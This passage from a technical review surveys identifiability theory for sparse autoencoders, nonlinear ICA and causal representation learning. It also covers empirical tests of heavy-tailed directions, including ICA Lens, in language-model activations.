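Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a definition that allows for errors. Imagine training two k-sparse SAEs independently on unlimited data from the same distribution. Let f and f′ be their encoders and D and D′ their dictionaries. The SAE is nearly identifiable if there is a matrix Π that only reorders atoms and flips their signs, such that

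‖f(h) − Πf′(h)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every activation h, and ‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D

The same matching has to align both the atoms and the codes. The definition is useful only when both tolerances are small, because almost any pair of SAEs would satisfy it if the tolerances were large enough.

Stable codes need to be a separate requirement, as the three-atom example suggests. Two runs could learn exactly the same d₁, d₂ and d₃, but one could encode (1.5, 0.866) as d₁ + d₂ and the other as 2d₁ + d₃. Nelson and colleagues prove this more generally by constructing, for any k of at least 2 and with enough dimensions and atoms, a dictionary for which every continuous k-sparse encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well. The two encoders activate different atoms on some inputs, as long as the activations use the ambiguous atoms.

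For k = 2, the construction uses the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, κ) and (κ, 1), scaled to length one, for some κ between 0 and 1. Either the first two or the last two can reconstruct any activation in the plane. With κ = 0.5, the activation (3, 3) has coefficients of 3 and 3 on the first two and about 2.24 and 2.24 on the last two.

This proves that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes, but not that trained SAEs have the problem. The construction puts every atom in a k-dimensional subspace, which no useful SAE in 768 dimensions would do. The paper's abstract describes the theory as showing that different runs are likely to disagree, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is.

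### Checking only the codes that occur

Nelson and colleagues then look for conditions that do guarantee stability. The full restricted isometry property is impractical to check, since with 4,096 atoms and k = 40 there are about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms. They propose an approximate version that covers only combinations found in the data. For almost every pair of independently drawn activations, the inequality must hold for the combined set of atoms active in their codes. Atoms that never appear in such a pair can overlap freely.

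The identifiability theorem also requires the data to be rich and diverse. The data are rich if, for every atom, some pair of activations shares only that atom, and if, for any two atoms, some pair of activations contains one atom each and has no active atoms in common. The data are diverse if, for each set of active atoms, the coefficients vary freely enough to fill some region of k-dimensional space. If both SAEs satisfy these conditions and have small enough reconstruction errors, their dictionaries and codes nearly match, with differences that shrink in proportion to the reconstruction error.

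The proof resembles Hillar and Sommer's but uses approximate subspaces instead of exact ones. Each set of active atoms defines a flat patch that approximates part of the activation cloud. Low error forces the patches of the two SAEs to lie close together, and the intersections of patches then identify individual atoms.

The diversity condition replaces an earlier one that was too weak. Nelson and colleagues discovered the problem after the paper's acceptance, when they formalised the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The original condition provided a varied batch of activations that used the same atoms in the first SAE, but the proof needed a batch that also shared its atoms in the second. The new condition provides such a batch. Lean checks a version without probabilities, and the step that derives the required batch from the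 new condition has only an ordinary written proof.

Natural variables could easily violate both data conditions. Suppose a "poodle" atom is active only when a "dog" atom is. Two activations that share the poodle atom then always share the dog atom, so the data are not rich. We could add any multiple of the dog atom to the poodle atom, adjust the coefficients, and get a different dictionary that is just as sparse. If the two coefficients always have the same ratio when both atoms are active, replacing the pair with a single combined atom would give a sparser description than the true one. The theorems of Hillar and Sommer, Garfinkle and Hillar, and Spielman and colleagues exclude this case too. Diversity fails for variables that are only on or off, because their coefficients take only one nonzero value.

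The theorem's error limit is also very strict. For k = 40 and activations of length one, I find no setting of its constants that allows an error above about 0.007 on any input, even with perpendicular atoms.

The SAEs that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, had average squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, or a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore explains what could make an SAE stable, but does not guarantee that these SAEs are stable.

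### Three obstacles in standard SAEs

Nelson and colleagues identify three ways standard SAEs depart from the classical theory. One is that ReLU and TopK SAEs normally allow only positive coefficients. A variable that can be positive or negative then needs two atoms pointing in opposite directions. Such a pair has a coherence of 1, the worst possible value, so the standard theorems no longer apply.

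That does not make the codes ambiguous, though. A positive multiple of one atom equals a negative multiple of its opposite, but an SAE with only positive coefficients can't use the second form. The same restriction rules out rewriting d₁ + d₂ as 2d₂ − d₃ in the three-atom example. The problem is mainly a lack of theory for positive codes, which *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* also leaves to future research. Nelson and colleagues avoid it by keeping the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, whatever their signs.

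Another obstacle is that the usual loss allows atoms that are active together to be nearly linearly dependent. Nelson and colleagues add a penalty based on the eigenvalues of the matrix of dot products between the atoms in a set. These eigenvalues are all 1 if the atoms are perpendicular, and the penalty is their average squared distance from 1. Eighty random atoms in 768 dimensions would score about 0.10. The standard TopK SAE trained on Pythia-160M scored 0.18. With the penalty, an SAE that allowed coefficients of both signs scored 0.11.

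A low score is encouraging but does not establish the approximate isometry condition, because the score is an average and the condition depends on the worst eigenvalue. If one of the 80 eigenvalues were zero, some combination of the atoms would cancel exactly, but the score would rise by only about 0.013. To save computation, the researchers also select the 80 atoms with the largest coefficients on a single input, instead of combining the active atoms from two inputs.

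The encoder is the remaining obstacle. Sparse coding is a hard search problem, but a standard encoder only multiplies the activation by one matrix and discards the small coefficients. For example, an encoder for the three-atom dictionary could take the dot product of the activation with each atom. For d₁ + d₂ it returns 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so it selects the right atoms but makes both coefficients 50% too large, because the atoms overlap. Different weights could correct this, but the right correction depends on which atoms are active, and the encoder uses the same weights for every input.

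Nelson and colleagues replace it with an encoder that revises its code over five rounds. This made the codes almost perfectly stable on the simpler of their two synthetic datasets, but less stable on activations from real models.

### The same answer or the right one

Nelson and colleagues' definition concerns agreement between runs, while the classical theorems concern recovering the dictionary that generated the data. A method can give the same answer on every run without recovering that dictionary. PCA returns the same perpendicular directions every time if the variances differ, even when the true directions are not perpendicular. Likewise, every run of an SAE might merge "dog" and "poodle" into the same combined atom. Nelson and colleagues therefore do not claim that a method meeting their condition finds the true causes of the data.

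The classical uniqueness theorems assume that sparse codes generated the activations. An SAE returns a dictionary whether or not this is true. If the activations followed an isotropic Gaussian distribution, any rotated copy of that dictionary would do equally well. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) drops the assumption of sparse data and studies the properties that optimal dictionaries have in general.

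Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret, but it is not conclusive either. Nelson and colleagues argue that if two SAEs find different candidate mechanisms, they cannot both be correct. This holds if the network has a single correct dictionary. But in the earlier example of a model that stores cities, one run could find the cities and another the attributes, and both would have found variables that the network uses.

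## Theory: nonlinear mixing and causally related variables

The uniqueness results so far assume that an activation is a weighted sum of hidden variables. This assumption is plausible for features that a network stores as directions, but much less so for the causes of its data. For example, the temperature outside affects a weather report through the writer's choice of words, and the network then passes those words through many nonlinear layers, so an activation could depend on the temperature in almost any way.

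Independence alone is not enough to recover hidden causes that have been mixed by an unrestricted nonlinear function, but extra information, such as labels, changes over time or interventions on the causes, can make recovery possible.

### Independent components that are not the sources

Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in 1999 that ICA has infinitely many solutions when nothing restricts the mixing function. One construction uses percentiles. Given two measurements x₁ and x₂, let y₁ be the percentile of x₁, and let y₂ be the percentile of x₂ among points with the same x₁. Whatever the value of x₁, y₂ is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, so y₁ and y₂ are independent. This works for any continuous data, even data with no independent causes.

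Suppose the true sources s₁ and s₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we measure x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. Then y₁ is the percentile of the sum, so it depends equally on both sources. Starting with x₂ instead gives a different pair of independent components, the first of which is the percentile of the difference. Linear ICA would find the true sources here, because it only uses linear combinations of the measurements and so can't compute percentiles.

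Rotations give further solutions. With linear mixing, only Gaussian sources stay independent after an arbitrary rotation. But a nonlinear function can stretch each source into a Gaussian, rotate the pair and then undo the stretch. For the uniform sources above, the point (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0) on the Gaussian scale. A 45° rotation moves it to (0.91, 0.91), and undoing the stretch gives (0.82, 0.82). Doing this to every point produces two new variables that are also uniform and independent, although each depends on both original sources.

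Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove a general theorem of this kind. Let z be a list of two or more independent variables with a probability density. There are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z and

∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere, for every i and j

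Changing any one of the original variables therefore changes all of the new ones. With suitable mixing functions, z and f(z) generate exactly the same data, so no method can identify the correct set from the data alone.

Unsupervised methods may still succeed on real data, but only if their built-in assumptions happen to suit it. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem covers arbitrary data, whereas real data may have structure that leads some models to the right answer.

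Locatello and colleagues also tested how often this happens. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a few noisy numbers and rebuilds the input from them. Each variant adds a penalty that encourages those numbers to be independent. The researchers trained 12,600 models, covering every combination of the six variants, six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven image datasets whose true factors were known. The seed and the penalty strength mattered more than the choice of variant. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. None of the six variants is designed to find sparse codes, so this is only indirect evidence about SAEs.

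### How a second variable restores uniqueness

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add an observed variable u to each data point, such as its position in a time series. The sources must be independent for any fixed u, but their distributions must change with u. Suppose two Gaussian sources have equal spread at one value of u, but one has twice the spread of the other at a second value. Their scatter plot is round at the first value and elliptical at the second, so a rotation leaves the first plot unchanged but tilts the second.

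Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, give a precise condition for how much the distributions must vary. They assume that each source has a density of the form

p(zᵢ | u) ∝ Qᵢ(zᵢ) exp(Tᵢ₁(zᵢ)λᵢ₁(u) + … + Tᵢₖ(zᵢ)λᵢₖ(u))

The functions Qᵢ and Tᵢⱼ stay the same in every context, while the parameters λᵢⱼ depend on u. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both change, k is 2 and the two T functions are z and z². With n sources there are nk parameters in all, which form a vector λ(u). The variability condition is that there are nk + 1 values of u for which the square matrix

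L = (λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(uₙₖ) − λ(u₀))

is invertible. In words, no weighted combination of the parameters stays constant across all the contexts.

For example, suppose two Gaussian sources have mean zero and variances u and u². Then k is 1, and each parameter is proportional to the reciprocal of a variance. At u = 1, 2 and 3, the reciprocals are (1, 1), (1/2, 1/4) and (1/3, 1/9). The changes from the first context are (−1/2, −3/4) and (−2/3, −8/9), which are not proportional, so L is invertible. If both variances were u, the two entries would always change by the same amount, and L would not be invertible. The sources' joint distribution would then be circularly symmetric in every context, so no amount of data would reveal a rotation.

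The proof compares two solutions that fit the data equally well. For each solution, one subtracts the log density of x in context u₀ from its log density in another context. The mixing function is the same in both contexts, so the terms that depend on it alone cancel. What remains is a linear equation in the T functions. Since L is invertible, the nk equations together imply

T(z) = A T̃(z̃) + c

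where z̃ and T̃ are the sources and functions of the other solution. The nonlinear ambiguity has become a linear one. Under mild further conditions, A only matches each source in one solution with a source in the other, so each recovered variable depends on a single true source, possibly through a curved function. An important exception is a set of Gaussian sources in which only the means change. If different topics merely shifted the averages of such sources, comparing topics would not settle the rotation.

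In a simulation, Khemakhem and colleagues mixed five sources with a neural network, using 40 time segments of 1,000 points each. They matched the recovered variables to the true ones and averaged the absolute correlations, a score called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). Their method scored above 0.95, while three autoencoders without the segment labels failed to recover the sources.

The result is harder to apply to a language model. The mixing function must be one-to-one, with no more sources than dimensions, which excludes superposition in general. For 768 Gaussian sources whose means and variances both vary, the theorem also requires 1,537 contexts. The paper originally extended the theorem to discrete observations, such as text, but Khemakhem and colleagues found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim.

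### Causes that influence one another

Real causes often depend on each other. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sink and a mirror in an image, which tend to occur together, although someone could remove the mirror and leave the sink. Causal representation learning uses this kind of separate change as its criterion for variables. It assumes that each variable has its own mechanism, a rule by which it depends on its causes, and that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same.

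Looking for independence in this setting can produce the wrong variables. In a small example from Squires and colleagues, Z₂ influences Z₁, and we observe two mixtures:

Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁
X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂, X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

Here ε₁ is noise independent of Z₂, and both have variance 1. Substituting the first equation into the others gives X₁ = 4Z₂ − 2ε₁ and X₂ = −3Z₂ + 2ε₁. The independent pair Z₂ and ε₁ therefore explains the data perfectly, although ε₁ is only the part of Z₁ that Z₂ does not determine. If legal citations depend on how formal the prose is, a method that looks for independence might likewise return "more citations than usual for prose this formal".

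Interventions can distinguish the two descriptions. A soft intervention changes how a variable depends on its causes. A perfect intervention removes that dependence but still lets the variable vary, and a do-intervention fixes its value. Suppose an intervention reduces the variance of Z₂ from 1 to 1/4. Subtracting the old inverse covariance matrix of X₁ and X₂ from the new one gives a matrix whose four entries are all 3. Each row is proportional to (1, 1), the coefficients of X₁ and X₂ in Z₂ = X₁ + X₂.

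This intervention identifies Z₂ but cannot distinguish Z₁ from ε₁, whereas a perfect intervention on Z₁ can. If it cuts the link from Z₂ and gives Z₁ a variance of 1, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8. In the alternative description, an intervention on the first variable could change only the variance of ε₁, so the variance of X₁ could not fall below the 16 contributed by 4Z₂.

Squires and colleagues prove that, when the mixing and the causal relationships are both linear, one perfect intervention on each variable, together with data collected without interventions, is enough to recover the variables and the causal graph. In the worst case, one intervention per variable is also necessary. The analyst does not need to know which variable each intervention changed. Intervening on a variable without causes changes the inverse covariance matrix by a matrix of rank one, while other interventions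 change it by a matrix of rank two. The algorithm finds the variables without causes, removes their directions and repeats the process for the variables downstream. With soft interventions, it recovers only which variables are upstream of which.

The data requirements can be large. In simulations with five hidden variables and ten observed ones, errors fell steadily as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. For a model based on gene expression data, where the effects were smaller, the researchers used one million to 100 million simulated samples.

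*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the theorem to cases with more hidden variables than observed ones, which makes it relevant to superposition. Like ICA, it uses statistics beyond the covariance. Other extensions relax the requirements on interventions. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) studies do-interventions that affect several variables at once, and *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) combines soft interventions with mixing that may be nonlinear.

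Von Kügelgen and colleagues (2023) allow both the mixing and the causal relationships to be nonlinear. They prove that two different perfect interventions on each variable are enough to recover the variables. The result requires a dataset from each intervention, but not pairs showing the same example before and after a change.

Lachapelle and colleagues (2021) instead assume that each action or time step directly affects only a few variables. A representation that mixes two variables makes an action on either one look like a change in both, so the correct representation needs the fewest connections. The pattern of connections must also single out every variable. For example, three actions that affect variables 1 and 2, variables 2 and 3, and variables 1 and 3 are enough, because each variable is the only one shared by some pair of actions. Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem uses overlapping sets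 of atoms similarly. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) applies the idea to biology, treating each genetic perturbation as a change to a small, unknown set of hidden variables.

| Result | Mixing | Extra data | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khemakhem and colleagues | Nonlinear, one-to-one | Contexts that vary the sources enough, with independence within each context | Usually each source, up to order and a curved rescaling |
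| Squires and colleagues | Linear, no more variables than dimensions | One perfect intervention per variable | Each variable, up to order and scale, and the causal graph |
| Leyes Carreno and colleagues | Linear, possibly more variables than dimensions | One perfect intervention per variable | The mixing and the causal model |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear, one-to-one | Two perfect interventions per variable | Each variable, up to order and a curved rescaling, and the causal graph |
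| Lachapelle and colleagues | Nonlinear, one-to-one | Actions or time steps that each affect few variables | Each variable, up to order and a curved rescaling |

All of these interventions change the causes before the data are generated, so they differ from editing a network's activations. An analyst of a language model can usually come closest to such an intervention by rewriting the input, for example by putting a sentence into the past tense.

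### When a classifier represents hidden variables linearly

Labels can also provide the extra information. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when training a network to classify its inputs forces it to represent the hidden variables linearly. In their setup, n hidden variables z produce an input through an unknown invertible function. The network turns this input into an activation h(z) with m dimensions, and a matrix U reads out a score for each class. The true class probabilities p and the network's probabilities q have the same form:

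p(y | z) = softmax(W*z) and q(y | z) = softmax(U h(z))

Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results. The network needs width n′, the rank of W* after subtracting its average row from each row. This rank is the number of independent directions in z that affect the label.

If m is at least n′, every network with the lowest possible loss satisfies

h(z) = Az + ν(z), with UA = W* and Uν(z) = 0

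This is because such a network must reproduce the true probabilities exactly. The log odds between two classes, meaning the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, are linear in z for the true labels and linear in h for the network. If the true log odds of rain against snow are 2z₁ − z₂, then some linear readout of h must also equal 2z₁ − z₂, however complicated the input is. Comparing enough pairs of classes recovers every direction in z that affects the label.

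The extra term ν(z) can be any nonlinear function, because it does not affect the readout's output. An SAE that reconstructs the whole activation would have to capture ν(z) too. The theorem also covers only the activation that feeds directly into the output. A language model is a classifier over possible next tokens, but its middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs, do not feed directly into the output.

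If m is smaller than n′, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder would ignore some direction in z that affects the label, so inputs that differ only in that direction would have the same activation but different correct probabilities. A nonlinear encoder can lower the loss by shifting the activation for some of these inputs. The only exception is a readout that gives every class the same score, and even a linear encoder can achieve a lower loss than that. Zhou and Klindt apply this argument to inputs whose activation is zero, which may not exist if the hidden variables are never negative, but the argument also holds along any line that the encoder ignores.

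They tested the threshold with n′ = 8 and 64 classes, varying the width from 2 to 10. At widths below 8, a nonlinear encoder always matched the true probabilities better than a linear one, while at 8 and above both were almost perfect. This does not show that superposition makes representations nonlinear, because the required width depends on the number of relevant directions, not the number of hidden variables. The proof also assumes that the variables fill some region of space, which variables that are exactly zero most of the time do not do.

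### From linear mixtures to single variables

Even when h(z) = Az, each neuron could respond to a mixture of variables. Zhou and Klindt describe two ways to avoid this.

One result applies when m, n and n′ are equal and activations cannot be negative. Each class sets the average values of the hidden variables, which are independent within the class and follow exponential distributions. The entropy of these distributions is the same for every class. Among networks with the lowest loss and a fixed amount of variation within classes, the one with the smallest average squared activation has exactly one variable per neuron.

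To see why mixing increases the average squared activation, suppose z₁ and z₂ both have mean 1 and variance 1 within a class. A neuron that represents z₁ alone has an average squared activation of 2. A neuron that represents (z₁ + z₂)/√2 has the same variance, but its average squared activation is 3. For the difference (z₁ − z₂)/√2, the average would be only 1, but the nonnegativity assumption rules it out because it is sometimes negative.

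Zhou and Klindt tested this with five hidden variables, 100 classes and ten random seeds. The networks learned an almost perfectly linear representation in every condition, but individual neurons lined up with the variables more slowly. After a million updates, only three of the ten runs had reached an MCC of 0.90. With enough weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, all ten reached it, and the median MCC was 0.987.

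The result held under some violations of the assumptions but not others. With weight decay, the MCC was still 0.968 when the variables were moderately dependent or when activations were not restricted to be positive, which suggests that weight decay can be enough without that restriction. But flipping 10% of the hidden variables' signs reduced the MCC to 0.770, and flipping half reduced it to 0.049.

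The other route allows more hidden variables than dimensions. Suppose W* = U*A*, so that the label depends only on the compressed measurements A*z. Suppose also that at most k variables are active at once and that the spark of A* is greater than 2k. Zhou and Klindt prove that, if m is at least n′, the learned matrix A has the same null space as A*. A therefore has the same spark, so each visible activation Az has only one k-sparse code.

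An analyst would still have to learn A from the activations, and this step limited recovery in Zhou and Klindt's experiment. They compressed 16 variables into eight dimensions, with one, two or three variables active at a time. Sparse coding with the correct dictionary recovered the variables almost perfectly, while a linear readout explained about half of their variance. When the method had to learn the dictionary, the MCC was about 0.86 with one active variable and fell as more became active. The network was linear by design, so the experiment does not show that a nonlinear network would learn the required representation.

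The researchers also looked for indirect evidence in real networks. If interpretable neurons correspond to true variables, they should have close matches in other networks trained on similar data. Neurons with higher interpretability scores had closer matches in all twelve comparisons between four image models. The pattern was weaker among three small language models and was not statistically significant for neurons compared between two macaques (p = 0.10 and 0.31). Shared training data or similar architectures could produce the same pattern even if the networks don't meet the theorems' conditions.

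### Recovering known concepts when they are correlated

Mueller, Lee and colleagues tested whether interpretability methods can separate concepts that occur together in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025). They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They then varied the correlation between positive sentiment and the science domain in the data used to train the interpretability methods, while keeping the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed.

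The researchers compared several SAEs with linear probes, which are classifiers trained on activations and concept labels. They also tested a sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from the difference between two sentences' activations. This design follows the idea of sparse changes, but the researchers paired the sentences at random. If each concept's values are equally common, two random sentences differ in about 2.4 of the four concepts on average, so the changes were not very sparse.

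Probes identified the concepts best until the correlation reached 0.9. Their scores were stable up to a correlation of about 0.5 and then declined. The sparse shift autoencoder scored lower at low correlations but remained stable even at the highest ones. Most SAE features were associated with only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A classifier's performance generally levelled off at about ten features.

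Mueller and colleagues then increased the feature most correlated with each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure what changed. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept by the sum of the effects on all values of the other concepts. The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across models, SAE types and correlation levels. Because the sum includes seven to nine other values, a score of 0.5 means that a typical side effect was about a quarter as large as the intended one. That is still substantial for features that had looked specific to one concept.

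Correlated training data does not seem to explain these side effects, since raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 increased selectivity in some cases and reduced it in others. Interactions between features do not explain them either. Changing two features together had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so a feature can affect several concepts on its own. Another possible explanation is that the feature that best detects a concept is not the one that controls it, but choosing features by their estimated effect on the output gave slightly lower selectivity.

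The main limitation is the small set of artificial sentences. The interventions also set features to five times their highest training value, and smaller changes might have been more selective. Still, the experiment shows that matching features to known concepts is not enough to predict what they do.

### Which assumptions an analyst can check

An analyst knows a layer's width and can see whether its activations are ever negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but residual stream values can be. The analyst can also measure whether candidate variables change differently across contexts, but this only partly tests Khemakhem and colleagues' variability condition, which concerns the true sources.

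If mixing is linear and an intervention affects a single variable, the inverse covariance matrix should change by a matrix of rank one or two. Squires and colleagues propose a statistical test based on this. An analyst could apply it to activations from matched sentences in the past and present tense. A change of rank far above two would show that switching tense altered more than one linear mechanism. A change of rank two would be weaker evidence that it altered only one, since interventions on two variables without causes would also produce it.

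The recovered variables are easy to test for independence. Any dependence would be evidence against their being independent sources. Independence within a single context would not confirm that they are the sources, because Locatello and colleagues' mixed alternatives are just as independent. Independence across many varied contexts would be stronger evidence.

Other assumptions are much harder to check. The number of hidden variables and their sparsity are usually what the analyst is trying to discover. The required width n′ is also unknown for real text, and analysts cannot learn it from a language model, because the rank of the model's output scores never exceeds the model's width. Invertibility is only partly testable, because an analyst can check whether the input text can be recovered from an activation, but not whether the text's causes can be recovered from the text. For example, if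 a weather report contains no information about the temperature, no method can recover the temperature from it.

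## Measurements: heavy tails and sparse firing in trained models

If a network stores sparse variables along particular directions, projections onto those directions should have heavier tails than projections onto random ones. Several groups have tested this in trained networks, using neurons, ICA components and SAE atoms as candidate directions. Projections onto the candidates usually do have heavier tails, but unequal activation lengths and the network's nonlinear functions can also produce heavy tails, so the result depends a lot on how the random directions are chosen.

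### Early comparisons with random directions

The earliest comparisons used image models, and they disagreed. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts that Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found individual neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. Bau and colleagues (2017) matched neurons to labelled concepts in images and found that rotating the axes destroyed these matches.

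The results may disagree because one test is more lenient than the other. Szegedy and colleagues looked at the images with the largest projections. This test is lenient because, if activations cluster by type of scene, the largest projections onto almost any direction will come from one cluster, and the images will look alike. Bau and colleagues compared a neuron's responses with a concept across a whole dataset, a test that a mixture of several detectors is much less likely to pass.

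Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) used kurtosis to detect preferred axes in the residual stream. If the axes are arbitrary, an activation's coordinates should look Gaussian. Heavier tails, caused by a few extreme coordinates, are evidence that some axes are preferred.

Neurons can score higher than random directions without being the best basis. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) scored directions in an early layer of the image model ResNet50 by the similarity of the five images with the largest projections onto each direction. Directions found by K-means, a clustering algorithm, scored higher than neurons, principal components or ICA components. However, the score favours K-means because each of its directions points towards a group of images with similar activations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural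 Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components give more complete and interpretable explanations of AlexNet, an older image model, than neurons do.

*Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* found a similar gap in a language model. The neuron basis was privileged as measured by kurtosis, but only 4% of the SAE's features lay mainly along one neuron and another 4% along two to ten, while the remaining 92% combined many neurons. A basis can therefore have unusual statistics even if few SAE features align with it. We can't tell from this alone whether the neurons or the SAE features are closer to the network's natural variables.

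### How long activations imitate sparse variables

Recall the Gaussian cloud in which 1% of the points, which here stand for tokens, are stretched to ten times their length. If the other 99% have unit variance, the projection onto any direction has

variance = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99

average fourth power = 3 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 302.97

excess kurtosis = 302.97 / 1.99² − 3 ≈ 73.5

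This is not far below the 95 of a variable that is on 1% of the time. If we write r for the factor by which an activation is longer or shorter than usual, the general formula is

excess kurtosis = 3 × (variance of r²) / (average of r²)²

Much smaller differences in length also matter. If r has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, every direction has an excess kurtosis of about 0.45. A random mixture of 768 Laplace sources has an average excess kurtosis of only 0.012, which this variation in length would obscure.

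Long activations also make random directions appear to fire sparsely. Suppose we count a direction as active when its projection is above 5. Ordinary tokens almost never pass this threshold, but about 31% of the long ones do, so a random direction is active on 0.3% of all tokens, as a selective feature might be. Other random directions are active on tokens from the same small set, so an analyst can detect the problem by checking whether supposedly separate features often fire on the same inputs.

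The replication found a version of that pattern. More than half of the SAE's features fired on fewer than one in 10,000 inputs. Almost all of these shared one encoder direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The cause may not have been length, but counting rarely active features would still have badly overstated the number of distinct variables.

The simplest remedy is to scale every activation to length one. This discards the activation's original length, although a transformer's layers already normalise the residual stream before using it. Another option is to measure kurtosis across the coordinates of a single activation, which doesn't depend on the activation's length. But this tests a set of axes together, so it can't test a single direction.

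### ICA Lens

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han studied the fairly small language models GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each residual-stream layer, they collected one million activations at random token positions in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They centred and whitened the activations, then ran the ICA algorithm FastICA. They scaled activations to length one before both the FastICA search and the kurtosis measurement.

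FastICA often fails to converge on such data. In GPT-2, it converged on only two of 12 layers when Liu and Han used unscaled activations. Scaling the activations raised this to eight, and accepting layers in which at least 95% of components had converged raised it to ten. For difficult layers, they halved the number of components until FastICA converged.

Liu and Han then compared the ICA directions with atoms from public SAEs and with 32,768 random directions per layer. In all three models, random projections were close to Gaussian, SAE atoms had heavier tails, and ICA directions had the heaviest. The near-Gaussian random projections suggest there was no serious length problem, since it would have affected them too.

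ICA should come first in this comparison because it searches for non-Gaussian directions. The search can also pick up chance patterns, but their effect is probably too small to explain the result. By the earlier calculation, a direction aimed at one point among a million Gaussian points has an excess kurtosis of about 0.6 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and about 5 in Gemma's 2,304. The GPT-2 components that Liu and Han use as examples have values from 23 to 298.

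The SAE result is more informative because SAE training does not maximise kurtosis, but it does reward sparse codes, so heavy tails are expected. Projecting onto atoms may also put SAEs at a disadvantage, because when two atoms overlap, the projection onto one includes part of the other. This interference makes the projection more Gaussian than the SAE's own coefficient. The ranking therefore does not show that ICA components are more natural than SAE features.

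### Heavy tails favour local patterns

Some heavy-tailed components respond to a single word, while others depend on much more of the text. To measure this, Liu and Han took each component's strongest examples and removed the text before the target token. They then restored it one token at a time, nearest first, until the component was again among the 15 strongest and had the same sign. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens needed, counting the target. They tested up to 11 tokens.

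Components that needed more context tended to have lower kurtosis, with rank correlations from −0.41 to −0.50 in the three models. In GPT-2, a component for the word "after" needs only one token of context and has an excess kurtosis of 298, while a component that responds to repeated section headers needs 7.7 tokens on average and has an excess kurtosis of 23.

Liu and Han suggest that this helps explain why earlier SAE research found higher interpretability scores for features with higher kurtosis. If a component depends on one word, that word appears in every top example, so an annotator can easily guess the pattern.

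Rarity may explain part of the correlation. An on/off variable with an excess kurtosis of 298 would be on for about 0.3% of tokens, and one with an excess kurtosis of 23 for about 3.6%. A particular word is rare, whereas a topic or document format usually persists for many tokens. Ranking directions by kurtosis would therefore put word detectors near the top even if the network relied just as much on its topic and format variables.

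### Can people describe the components?

Liu and Han sampled 50 components from each model, including some from the embedding layer. Expert annotators examined the strongest examples, proposed a label, and wrote new prompts that should or should not activate the component. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 with high confidence. Of all the components, 54 mainly concerned individual words and 33 short phrases, but others tracked broader patterns. For example, one GPT-2 component scored 21.5 on a sentence about when to fight a dragon in a video game, and 0.2 on a grammatically similar sentence about leaving a dinner.

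A second expert tested the 127 high-confidence labels with new prompts and judged 121 supported and six partly supported. This expert knew the original labels, so the check was not blind. A bigger problem is that the annotators did not label random directions under the same protocol. They might have found reasonable descriptions for some of those too, so we can't say how many of the 142 labels depend on ICA. The prompt tests still make the individual labels fairly convincing.

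The benchmark results are a stronger comparison for ICA, though again they don't include random directions. Liu and Han used two tests from SAEBench, a standard SAE benchmark. One selects the few features that best separate a class of texts, such as world news, from the others, and trains a classifier only on those features. ICA performed about as well as public SAEs and better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma, it also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries.

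The other test removes the features most associated with a class and measures the effect on classifiers for that class and for the others. If the features are good, removing them should mainly affect the classifier for that class. ICA did better than the SAEs when Liu and Han removed a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs caught up and could overtake it when they removed more. A few hundred features are a large share of an ICA basis but a tiny share of an SAE dictionary with tens of thousands, so removing that many ICA components disturbs far more of the activation. Liu and Han warn that this test can be sensitive to its settings.

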